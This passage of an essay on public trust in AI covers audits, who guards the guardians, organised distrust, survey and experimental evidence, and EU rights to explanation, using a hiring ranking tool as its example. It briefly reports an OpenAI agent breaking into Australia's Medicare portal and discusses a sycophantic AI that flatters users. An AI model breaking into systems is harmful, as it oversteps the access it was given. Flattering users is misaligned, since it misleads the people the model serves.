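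AI auditing could easily go this way, since the first European standard published for the AI Act covers providers' procedures rather than how biased a system may be. In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) similarly complain that accountability in AI consists of one class of experts reporting to another. They warn that a checklist lets an organisation signal concern about ethics without examining what would make its system worthy of trust.

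In the 2021 model, norms need visible sanctions, so an audit scheme that every company passes would not qualify. But the people running a scheme could make it look strict by failing a few small companies each year, and the public would have trouble noticing that the audits were still done for show. Someone has to repeat a sample of the audits to check whether they were any good, and the public then has to trust whoever does the checking.

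### Guarding the guardians

In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), the sociologist Susan Shapiro argued that this problem has no end. When people can't rely on personal relationships, societies appoint guardians such as inspectors, licensing boards and insurers, but people then have to trust the guardians too. Shapiro argued that these safeguards increase the opportunities for abuse, and that societies often respond to their failure by conferring still more trust, which she compared to throwing good money after bad.

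Recent AI policy fits her description. A bill before the US Congress would license private evaluators of AI companies, so people would have to trust the official who grants the licences. The Australian government planned a new regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare portal, and Australians will have to trust that regulator.

One solution is for the public to hold overseers to account. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that institutions stay honest because the people they police also judge their reputation. This is plausible in a village that decides when its members may harvest, because everyone will soon hear if the warden lets his cousin start early. It is less plausible for a regulator of hiring tools, because applicants don't see whom it inspects or what it overlooks. Its reputation therefore depends on journalists, researchers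 and other officials.

These other officials offer a second way out, because oversight can form a loop. In New York, the city's consumer department oversees employers, the state Comptroller audits the department, and voters, many of whom apply for jobs, elect the Comptroller. Neither body has to be perfectly trustworthy as long as someone with different interests can expose its failures, as the Comptroller exposed the department's.

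O'Neill accepts that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. In her view, people need trust because guarantees are never complete. Shapiro's argument therefore shows that oversight cannot make trust unnecessary, but it does not refute the more modest claim that oversight can make trust more reasonable.

### People with reason to distrust

Both researchers who proposed the 2021 model later joined in criticising it. In a 2023 paper, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues argue that people in marginalised groups, especially those in several at once, can be right to distrust AI that experts have certified as trustworthy. They add in a footnote that a regulatory system for AI is "hardly a comfort" to people who have experienced the law as entrenching inequality.

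Trusting means accepting the risk of betrayal, which is easier for people with money and security. An applicant with two other offers loses little if a ranking tool treats her unfairly. An unemployed applicant whose benefits are about to run out loses much more, so she can reasonably demand better evidence before trusting the same tool. This difference doesn't mean that either applicant has misunderstood the tool. Knowles and colleagues infer that trustworthiness is at least partly subjective, but their example would also fit a simpler view, in which the tool is equally reliable for both applicants but one needs it to be more reliable.

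The other part concerns who benefits. It draws on the sociologist Herbert Gans, who argued in 1994 that the idea of an "undeserving poor" persists because it is useful to other people, for example by giving them someone to blame for social problems. Knowles and colleagues think AI systems used to detect benefit fraud revive this idea and make it look objective. One of their examples is SyRI, which the Dutch government used in poorer neighbourhoods. If a government wants such a system to single out poor people, better auditing will only help the government do so accurately.

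The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a serious problem for the thesis that enforcement creates trust. The parents saw strict enforcement against themselves, which the courts upheld for years. The thesis needs to specify that people see authorities enforce the law against the deployer and that the law protects the people subject to the system. Even then, a parent who lost her home while the courts sided with the authorities has good reason to doubt the next regulator. *Rebuilding Trust*, a paper from the group Queer in AI, adds that institutions have long excluded marginalised groups from both developing and overseeing technology.

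Knowles and colleagues propose that developers start from problems the most vulnerable people have, listen to those people, and assess the finished system with them before and after release. They also want the public to have real opportunities to reject a system, for instance through "People's Councils". The power to reject is probably the most important of these proposals, because an organisation can consult people and then ignore them. Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not show how common such distrust is.

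Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that standards and audits alone can't produce trust. They regard trust as a moral relationship in which one side accepts vulnerability and the other takes on obligations such as honesty and respect. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which personhood comes from relationships with others. They recommend that developers work with communities over the long term and record whom they consulted and how the consultation changed the system.

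If an employer treats applicants fairly only because it fears a fine, applicants can rely on its behaviour, but it hasn't shown them any goodwill, and they might expect it to cheat as soon as inspections stopped. Knowles and Richards could accept this, since they claim that people can trust the system that restrains employers, not that regulation makes people trust the employers themselves. Trust in the system may be the only kind available to someone applying for dozens of jobs at companies she will never hear from again, and this is the situation for which Luhmann thought system trust was needed. Schools, clinics and benefits offices deal with the same people for years, so the relationship that Amugongo and colleagues describe, with examples from healthcare and education, is a more realistic goal there.

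### Organised distrust

Several of these objections share the worry that oversight requires people to trust yet another authority. Some political theorists answer that good institutions work because they are built on distrust of everyone in them. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called this the paradox of democracy. Elections, independent courts, divided powers and fixed terms of office are all precautions against incompetence or corruption among people in power. These safeguards make it safer for citizens to trust, much as insurance makes it safer to take a risk. John Braithwaite, a criminologist, gave the example of a jury, which has twelve members instead of one partly because some jurors may be corrupt.

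In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) applies this idea to the people who supervise AI. He distinguishes those who can influence a decision before it takes effect, such as a recruiter who sees the tool's ranking, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeal panel. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives. The recruiter may trust software too readily or be bored and short of time, while the auditor may want the client to hire them again next year.

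He condenses Sztompka's list into six principles, mainly for public bodies. Suppose a city council wants to use the ranking tool:

- Justification: the council must explain in writing why it needs the tool, with evidence that its recruiters can catch the tool's mistakes.
- Periodical mandates: it must change auditors from time to time.
- Collective decisions: more than one person must confirm important decisions.
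- Limited powers: no single overseer should control everything, and overseers should be skilled enough to check one another.
- Accountability: rejected applicants can appeal, and may be able to sue.
- Transparency: the council must reveal whether human review is real, and publish the results of testing it.

Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives where they apply, but he is less sure that they improve competence. New auditors know less about the tool than the ones they replace, and groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them. For certain biometric identification systems, the AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements. The second person may still make it harder for the first to abuse the system.

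Organised distrust improves the thesis because it aims first at trustworthiness and treats trust as a possible result, as O'Neill would want. It also gives people who distrust institutions a way to act on their distrust. An applicant can appeal while still suspecting the council of discrimination, and her appeal may reveal a fault that contented applicants would have missed. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* argues more generally that distrust can prevent misconduct when it works through proper oversight, and that people can trust and distrust the same organisation in different respects.

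The Netherlands and Australia already had appeals, ombudsmen, courts and parliaments when the benefits scandal and Robodebt happened. These checks failed for years because the bodies either deferred to the agency or couldn't make it change. The court that ended SyRI, by contrast, could bind the government. Oversight therefore gives people a good reason for trust only if at least one of the oversight bodies is independent and can impose a result.

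Appeals also help only people who know they have something to appeal. For hiring tools, checks that start without a complaint, such as random inspections and repeat audits, probably matter more. Sztompka's paradox describes how a culture of trust grows in a democracy over time, and Laux claims only that the same approach "could" generate well-placed trust in AI. People won't feel protected by safeguards they never hear of. Hearing of them may also make people wonder why AI needs so many.

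This idea makes the thesis defensible as an account of when the public would be justified in trusting AI, but not as a prediction that it will. The trust it justifies is also less comfortable than people's trust in food or aircraft, which they rarely think about. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) uses the phrase "watchful trust" in discussing AI in public authorities. An applicant with this attitude would accept the council's ranking tool for now and expect her union, a newspaper or an auditor to keep looking for its faults.

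## What surveys and experiments show about institutions and trust

Knowles and Richards had no data on whether visible enforcement leads people to trust AI. Other researchers have since asked people both how much they trust AI and what they think of the rules. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the 47-country survey in which 46% of people were willing to trust AI. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The team, led from the University of Melbourne, received some of its funding from KPMG, an accounting firm that sells advice on AI governance, but says it worked independently.

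The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in human resources. Willingness to trust AI was highest for healthcare (52%) and lowest for human resources (42%), which includes hiring tools. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, but only 43% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. People in emerging economies were more trusting than people in advanced ones (57% versus 39%) and more satisfied with the rules (55% versus 37%).

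Gillespie and colleagues then compared four possible influences on trust in AI and on acceptance, meaning approval of its use. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once and allows for measurement error.

| Influence | What it covers | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Adequacy of laws and safeguards; confidence in organisations that develop or use AI | 0.62 | 0.17 |
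| Benefits | Benefits people expect from AI | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| AI literacy | Knowledge, skill and training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Risks | Concern about harm from AI | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If two people differ by one standard deviation on the institutional factor but match on the other three, the model predicts that their trust will differ by 0.62 standard deviations. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes.

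The institutional factor's lead over expected benefits is smaller for acceptance. Its direct link to acceptance is 0.17, and its indirect link through trust is 0.27 (0.62 × 0.43, where 0.43 is the link between trust and acceptance), for a total of 0.44. The total for expected benefits, calculated the same way, is 0.32. People may therefore accept an AI system largely because they find it useful, even if they have doubts about who controls it.

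### What the institutional factor measures

The figure of 0.62 supports Knowles and Richards less strongly than it first appears to, because everyone answered all the questions at the same sitting. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their data can't establish causation. Someone who already likes AI may assume that it is well regulated.

Some of the questions about regulation also resemble those about trust. One of the four items on regulation asks whether there are enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with AI, and another asks whether the law helps make its use safe. The model's measure of trust includes whether people think AI systems are safe and secure. A person who thinks AI is safe would probably agree with all three statements, so part of the 0.62 may come from this overlap.

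The institutional factor combines the belief that the rules are adequate with the belief that governments, universities, hospitals, technology companies and other businesses will develop and use AI in the public's interest. Knowles and Richards treat these beliefs separately.

The published correlations allow a rough separation. Perceived adequacy of regulation has a correlation of 0.67 with trust, confidence in the organisations has one of 0.54, and the two have a correlation of 0.51 with each other. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors then gives:

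Adequacy of regulation: (0.67 − 0.54 × 0.51) / (1 − 0.51²) ≈ 0.53

Confidence in organisations: (0.54 − 0.67 × 0.51) / (1 − 0.51²) ≈ 0.27

Among people equally confident in the organisations, those who think the rules are adequate still trust AI considerably more. Knowles and Richards would predict this, and it is better evidence for their view than the combined figure. But the calculation leaves out benefits, literacy and risk, and it does not correct for the overlap between the questions.

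It's also unclear what people were judging when they rated the rules, because 83% knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Since 43% thought the rules adequate, at least a quarter of respondents must have approved of rules without knowing of any. In the Czech Republic, 5% knew of any such rules and 36% thought them adequate. The theory could still be right, because system trust, as Luhmann described it, doesn't require people to know the rules, and few could name the law that keeps their milk safe. But most respondents can't have been reporting that they had seen a regulator at work, and were probably expressing a general sense of whether somebody was in charge.

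The EU's AI Act had been in force for several months when the survey took place, yet people in countries covered by it were no more aware of AI regulation, and no more satisfied with it, than people in other advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues think this is because the first obligations did not apply until February 2025. This is consistent with the view of Knowles and Richards, who would not expect an unenforced law to reassure anyone. But people would also have given the same answers if they paid no attention to regulation.

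Income may explain some of the link too. 69% of people with high incomes thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, and people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI. They risk less by trusting, so they may worry less about both the technology and the law.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

A single survey can't show whether trust changes along with views of regulation, but 17 of the countries had also taken part in 2022. Over those two years, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, the share who considered it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. The average rating of how adequate regulation was stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale.

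Views of the law therefore can't explain the overall decline. The other factors in the model don't easily explain it either. Expected benefits hardly changed in most countries, and although people became somewhat more concerned about risks, risk has a weight of only −0.08 in the model. Confidence in the organisations using AI may have dropped, but the team published no trend for it. The team's explanation is that people had used AI more by 2024 and had learned its limits. If so, direct experience lowered trust for reasons that had little to do with institutions, at least for the tools people use themselves.

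The averages for individual countries are more revealing.

| Country | Willingness to rely on AI, 2022 and 2024 | Adequacy of regulation, 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4.1, 4.1 | 3.4, 4.0 |
| Japan | 4.0, 3.3 | 3.3, 3.5 |
| Brazil | 5.0, 4.4 | 4.4, 4.4 |
| Germany | 4.2, 3.6 | 4.1, 3.7 |

South Koreans became much more satisfied with their country's rules but no more willing to rely on AI. In Japan, satisfaction with the rules rose a little, while willingness to rely on AI fell further than anywhere else. Only Germany fits well with the theory that perceived regulation increases trust. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the two changes is about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance with so few countries. This is a crude test, because different people answered in each year and the published averages are rounded. Still, a strong causal effect of perceived regulation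 on trust should have produced a clearer correlation.

The same data allow a rough check of how a public failure of oversight affects trust. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, between the two surveys. Willingness to rely on AI fell by 0.4 points in Australia, from 3.9 to 3.5, and by the same amount in Canada, France and the United Kingdom, where no such report had appeared. Satisfaction with regulation fell by 0.3 points in Australia and 0.4 in Canada.

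The Netherlands, which had the childcare benefits scandal, doesn't stand out either. Its average trust in AI in the later survey was 3.6, the same as Canada's and New Zealand's and between Germany's 3.5 and Belgium's 3.7. There is no Dutch figure from before the scandal to compare this with, and Robodebt used simple automation rather than AI, so people may not have connected either scandal with the survey's questions. The victims may well have lost trust without moving the national average, but there is no sign here that these scandals left the wider public unusually distrustful of AI.

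### Trust in government and trust in AI

If people extended their general trust in institutions to AI, countries with trusted governments should be comfortable with it. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) tested a similar idea with a 2025 survey that asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. More people expected better tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%) than fair treatment (35%), openness about where AI was in use (34%) or protection of personal information (32%). About 35% had no confidence in any of the six.

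The analysts then looked for attitudes associated with confidence in more of the outcomes. The most important "by far" was the belief that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. Trust in the national government and trust in the civil service, entered as separate variables, had weaker links. The result therefore avoids part of the problem with the Melbourne model, because it separates confidence in regulation from confidence in the institution using the AI. It does so only partly, since the government is both regulator and deployer here, and someone who thinks it handles technology well will naturally expect it to handle AI well.

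People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust were not necessarily more optimistic. In Norway, Iceland and Ireland, among others, more than 40% of people had no confidence in any of the six outcomes. This is probably because national averages reflect many other things, such as how well digital services already work and what the local news has reported.

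*Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania, chosen because they have the highest and lowest rates of generative AI use in the EU. In a three-month period in 2025, 48.4% of Danes used it, compared with 17.8% of Romanians. Danes also trust their institutions far more. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament, and the gaps between the two countries in trust in parliament, government and the legal system ranged from 28 to 45 percentage points. Yet average trust in AI was 3.8 out of 7 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania.

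The Romanians rated the safeguards around AI more highly than the Danes did, at 4.2 against 3.7. They also trusted AI more, even though they trusted parliament less. Lucau and colleagues suggest that people judge a parliament mainly by its integrity and good intentions, but also judge AI by what it can do and who builds it. They acknowledge that two countries can't establish a general rule. The samples also differ in education. In the trust survey, 56% of the Romanians had degrees, compared with 45% of the Danes, and graduates tend to trust AI more.

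Low trust in institutions might make AI more attractive. A job applicant who thinks recruiters hire their friends may prefer to be ranked by an AI tool. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, call this the "substitution pathway" and contrast it with a "stewardship pathway", in which people welcome AI because they expect legitimate institutions to govern it. They cite an experiment by Molina and Sundar on online content moderation, in which distrust of humans was associated with more trust in AI under some conditions. If both pathways are common, their effects could partly cancel out in a national average.

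Flanders and Nungsari could not tell the pathways apart in their data, which came from the World Values Survey and covered 40,960 people in 24 country samples. The best predictor of thinking AI good for humanity was general optimism about science and technology, which was among the leading predictors in every sample. Particular kinds of trust mattered only in some countries and social groups. These findings are a difficulty for any theory that puts institutions first. They don't contradict the Melbourne study, because "good for humanity" is a broader judgement than trust. But the Melbourne model had no measure of optimism about science, and someone very optimistic about science might both trust AI and assume that the authorities can manage it.

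In China, institutional trust seems to affect which AI people trust. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and compared their views of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT. Those with more trust in institutions felt a stronger emotional attachment to DeepSeek relative to ChatGPT, and judged its competence and reliability more favourably.

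Huang and colleagues interpret this as people judging a domestic product by their view of the state that regulates it. That is a kind of institutional trust, but not the kind Knowles and Richards had in mind, because users may be responding to nationality or patriotism rather than to evidence of enforcement. The participants were also mostly young, many were students, and all had found a way to use a product that is restricted in China. For regulators, the finding suggests that a trusted national system could lend credibility to domestic AI whether or not a particular product deserves it.

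### What happens when people hear about safeguards

Researchers can also ask people to predict their own reactions. In a survey, Gillespie and colleagues listed eight safeguards and asked respondents whether each would make them more willing to trust an AI system.

| Safeguard | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Right to opt out of having one's data used | 86% |
| Monitoring of accuracy and reliability | 84% |
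| Staff training in responsible use | 84% |
| Human power to correct or override the system | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies on responsible use | 84% |
| Compliance with international standards | 83% |
| Clarity about who is accountable | 82% |
| Assurance by an independent third party | 74% |

Independent assurance came last by eight points. It is the closest item on the list to an external audit, which Knowles and Richards considered essential. Respondents weren't asked why, and they may not have known what "independent assurance" meant. They may also have suspected, with some reason, that the company would choose and pay the assessor. Rules made by public authorities did much better, so the result counts more against private certification than against oversight in general.

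However, these answers are a poor guide to whether the safeguards would increase trust. It is easy to agree that a safeguard would be reassuring, and about three-quarters or more of respondents agreed for every safeguard listed. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, the share saying such measures would increase their trust rose from 72% to 80%, while trust itself fell.

Experiments are more informative than ordinary surveys because researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. They are also less common. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12% on survey experiments.

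In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest report two experiments on safeguards for government AI in Belgium. All participants read about three hypothetical federal projects to detect damaged roads, predict tax fraud and follow crowds through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy. The researchers then randomly divided participants into 12 groups in the first experiment and eight in the second, and told most groups about different safeguards.

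In the first experiment, some people read that the government would give the projects a legal basis and had hired independent data lawyers to supervise them. Some also read that decisions would always be explainable and that officials would not use AI to catch minor mistakes. Others read about limits on data collection. The second experiment described extra checks for discrimination, a tamper-proof record of who had looked at the data, and civil servants who would review every result before a decision.

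Trust differed little between the groups, and a slight gain from the information on discrimination and data security did not hold up under further analysis. People's existing attitudes predicted their trust much better. Those worried about privacy consistently trusted the projects less, as did those who reported discrimination. Similarly, in the OECD survey, 40% of people who feared discrimination had no confidence in any of the six outcomes. One Belgian respondent described losing benefits because a computer had mixed up a date with their mother's, and a paragraph about safeguards was unlikely to outweigh that experience.

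How much this counts against the theory depends on how one interprets what the groups were shown. They read a government's promises about its own projects, and Knowles and Richards never expected self-certification to work. The supervising lawyers were supposedly independent, but the government had hired them, and the groups read nothing about the lawyers having stopped anything. Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed campaign groups, and found that these groups judged new projects by past scandals rather than by each project's safeguards. The researchers conclude that ethical guidelines may be more useful for preventing the next scandal than for winning people over in the short term.

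*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues) tested whether it matters which institution uses the AI. In late 2021 and early 2022, 4,198 people in the United States each read one of eight short descriptions of a police tool. In each description, either the local sheriff or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used the tool, which either predicted where crime would happen or looked for misconduct by officers. In half the versions, the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

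People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale (0.24 standard deviations), which is a clear effect but small by the usual conventions. The gap differed by party, with Republicans trusting the sheriff more by 0.64 points and strong Democrats trusting the sheriff slightly less. Trust in the tool therefore depended partly on how people already felt about the agency. Support for the plan itself barely changed, averaging 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI.

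In the study by Schiff and colleagues, an agency's admission that it lacked expertise made no difference. This casts doubt on the view that the public rewards capable institutions, because people who ignore such an admission may also ignore evidence of expertise. The study tested the capacity of a deployer rather than a regulator, and the admission was mild, since the agency added that it hoped to improve. Even so, the result suggests that the people a regulator protects may barely notice its staffing and technical skill, which determine much of what it can do.

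### Certificates and warnings

Certificates are supposed to solve this problem by turning an expert's judgement into something anyone can recognise. The evidence that they increase trust is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no increase. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports similarly mixed results from other industries. A 2016 study found that seals of approval on shopping websites made customers more trusting, while a 2008 study found that labels had no effect, perhaps because people didn't recognise or understand them. In a survey of investors who had used automated financial advisers, about 71% said professional certification was very important in choosing one, but this again measures what people believe matters to them.

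Some researchers explain the disagreement with a "trust tipping point", but they describe it differently. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, a label raises trust in a system that seems less trustworthy but adds nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap*, labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and lose their effect at both extremes. If applicants strongly distrust a ranking tool, a certificate could therefore raise their trust a good deal on the first account but would do very little on the second.

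In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers assigned 2,610 people to see one of three warnings or no label on an AI system that told users what they wanted to hear. Disclosing only that the adviser was AI had no effect. A warning about its flattery reduced trust in its moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. A warning about the effects of flattery reduced them by 0.16 and 0.11. The largest of these reductions would move a person with average trust from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd.

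The warnings had even less effect on how far people followed the system's advice. A regulator that required such labels could therefore find that people said they trusted the system less but behaved almost as before. The reverse could happen with certificates, which might affect what people buy or sign up for without changing their survey answers.

Complying with some legal duties may reduce trust in an organisation. Lucau and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust, apparently because others saw their work as less legitimate. When the AI Act begins to require employers to tell applicants about ranking tools, employers that do so may look worse than those that don't. Regulators could limit this by penalising employers that fail to disclose, and applicants need the information in any case.

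None of these experiments showed people an authority catching and punishing a deployer, which is what Knowles and Richards think produces trust. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group of job seekers that a regulator had fined an employer for using a biased ranking tool, a second group that the regulator had inspected employers and found no breach, and a third group nothing. This would still measure only the effect of a single news story, whereas people's confidence in food or aircraft grew over decades.

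### What kind of regulation people want

People can want AI regulated without trusting the institutions that would regulate it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries and higher among people who considered AI risky. Support did not depend on trust in government or in technology companies.

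The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents repeatedly chose between two proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

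Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. They preferred government to company control, and international to national rules, by only about three points each. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government control, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards company control.

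Lundgren and Tallberg also varied the setting. People preferred government control of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI in the workplace, perhaps because they think of employers as responsible for their own workplaces. The workplace is the setting of the ranking tool, and the one where a theory of trust through public oversight depends most on people caring who does the overseeing. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked whom people would like to see in charge, and someone with no preference might still be reassured by an effective regulator.

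Highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs favoured government control more strongly than other respondents did and cared less about putting safety first. The officials and executives who write the rules for AI probably come mostly from this group, so they may overestimate how much the public cares who regulates AI.

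## What explanations of a single system can and cannot do

Someone who doesn't mind whether a government or a company regulates hiring software may still want to know why it scored her low. AI researchers have paid a lot of attention to explanations like this. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI*, sorted 329 papers by theme and put 53 under explainability and transparency, the largest theme, and only five under accountability. Knowles and Richards think explanations matter far less to the public than this interest suggests. Whether they are right depends partly on what is being explained.

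### What an explanation could tell the applicant

Suppose the ranking tool gives the applicant 64 out of 100, and recruiters read only applications that score at least 70. She could ask how the tool works, why it gave her 64, or why the employer thought it was suitable for choosing staff.

An engineer might say that the tool converts each application into a few hundred numbers, and that a neural network trained on past hires combines them into a score. This is true of every applicant, so it doesn't help a rejected applicant understand why she was rejected. An explanation of her score might be that a two-year career gap lowered it by eight points and the lack of a certificate lowered it by seven. To justify using the tool, the employer would have to say who tested whether high scorers do the job better, and why it set the cut-off at 70. Knowles and Richards quote Maranke Wieringa, a researcher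 on algorithmic accountability, who wrote that a system's transparent workings "do not tell you why it was deemed 'good enough' at decision making".

| What she asks | Understanding her rejection | Appealing against it | Proving a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the tool work? | Hardly helps | Hardly helps | Could help an expert find a flaw |
| Why did I get 64? | Helps most | Shows her what to dispute | Helps if the reason is itself unlawful |
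| Why did you think the tool fit for use? | Helps a little | Lets her object to the cut-off or the tool | Could reveal missing tests or ignored warnings |

The reasons for her score are most useful if the tool has made a mistake about her. For example, she may have worked throughout those two years, and the tool misread a date. She would notice this at once, but an auditor checking thousands of applications would have no reason to doubt the date.

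These reasons are less useful for finding discrimination. She would have scored 72 without the gap or 71 with the certificate, and either score would have got her application read. An employer worried about a lawsuit could truthfully mention only the certificate. Even if it mentioned the gap, she wouldn't know how the tool treats men with gaps. If the tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, each of the 58 rejected women could get an accurate explanation of her own score without learning that the tool selects men at a higher rate.

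### Whether the public needs explanations

Knowles and Richards claim that explanations of AI's inner workings don't directly promote public trust and may even erode it. But they think an organisation shouldn't let an AI system contribute to a decision unless someone can explain to the relevant experts how it works.

Their reasons are the scale of AI use, the public's lack of expertise, and the risk that an explanation will seem to make people responsible for judging each system themselves.

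The point about scale holds for trust in AI generally, since nobody will read an explanation of every system that scores or screens them. But the applicant is asking about one decision that went against her, and a right to ask can be valuable even if most people rarely use it.

She needs no mathematics to understand that a career gap lowered her score by eight points, so lack of expertise is a poor reason to withhold that fact, though it is a good reason not to send her a description of a neural network. Knowles and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2022 review, where they report that people subject to AI are thought to care less about how a system works than about why it reached a result. They add that a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for another result, may help these people act even if they don't understand the system. In the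 47-country survey, AI literacy had a far weaker link to trust than views of institutions did, which also supports the view that technical knowledge does little for trust.

The claim that explanations shift responsibility onto the public is the most original part of the argument, but Knowles and Richards offer no evidence that people draw this conclusion. The danger seems more real in how laws are designed. If a regulator mostly waits for complaints, as New York City's consumer department did, a right to an explanation may give it an excuse to keep waiting, on the grounds that applicants can look after themselves.

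Knowles and Richards also want the public to be able to challenge AI systems, and they expect lawsuits to help establish what is acceptable. It's hard to challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so their position is closer to their opponents' than their claim about explanations suggests.

### The case for giving reasons

Regulators judge a system by its overall record, so they might be satisfied with a hiring tool that is right about 95% of 1,000 applicants, even though 50 people would still have received a wrong result. An applicant can't learn from an audit report whether she is one of the 50. A right to appeal doesn't help her much either if she has to guess what to dispute. She might send better references when the real problem was a misread date. Many people would also say that the employer owes her reasons even if its decision was correct, because it was a decision about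 her.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, argued in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the result. It could list the main factors, show whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or explain why two similar cases led to different decisions.

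Explaining a decision doesn't require the provider to publish the model. An engineer can change one detail of an application, run the tool again and see what happens to the score. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore distinguish explanation from transparency, and think this reduces the conflict with trade secrets.

They also show how to measure how accurate an explanation is. Suppose a separate program explains the applicant's result with a simple rule, such as "people with a career gap and no certificate score below 70." An engineer makes 100 small changes to her application and, after each one, compares the rule's prediction with the tool's score. If the two agree 95 times, the explanation is 95% faithful for cases like hers. A regulator could set a minimum agreement rate and examine the five disagreements.

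Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't think anyone should have to explain every decision, because explanations take time and money. A hospital asks new doctors to explain their diagnoses to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors could see fewer patients if they had to explain theirs too. Society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person making it, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there is reason to suspect an error. The rejection clearly affects the applicant, and if she found an error she could ask the employer to reconsider. But a standard rejection letter gives her little reason to suspect one, so she may need the explanation to show that she should get one.

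They recommend holding AI, for now, to the standard of explanation that the law sets for humans. In hiring, that standard could require very little, since recruiters seldom have to tell rejected applicants anything, as Galina Meister discovered when a German company turned her down. The argument about the 50 wrong results supports a stronger right to an explanation than that standard gives.

They also accept that explanations aren't always the best tool. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in statistics, and a system that is easy to explain may be less accurate. But statistics can't show who was to blame for a particular decision, so a court deciding whether the employer wronged this applicant would still need to know what happened in her case.

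### Rights to an explanation in European law

The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions and entitles people subject to them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, which is not itself binding. In 2017 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no right to have individual decisions explained. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since largely created one.

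The SCHUFA case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned who has to provide the information. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The judges saw that this argument would leave a gap. If only the lender made the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ information about the logic behind her score, and the lender couldn't, because lenders generally don't have that information. The Court counted the score itself as a decision partly for this reason and partly because, according to the German court, a low score almost always led to refusal. An applicant could probably use the same reasoning to demand an explanation from the ranking tool's provider.

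The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet judged that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which didn't match the refusal.

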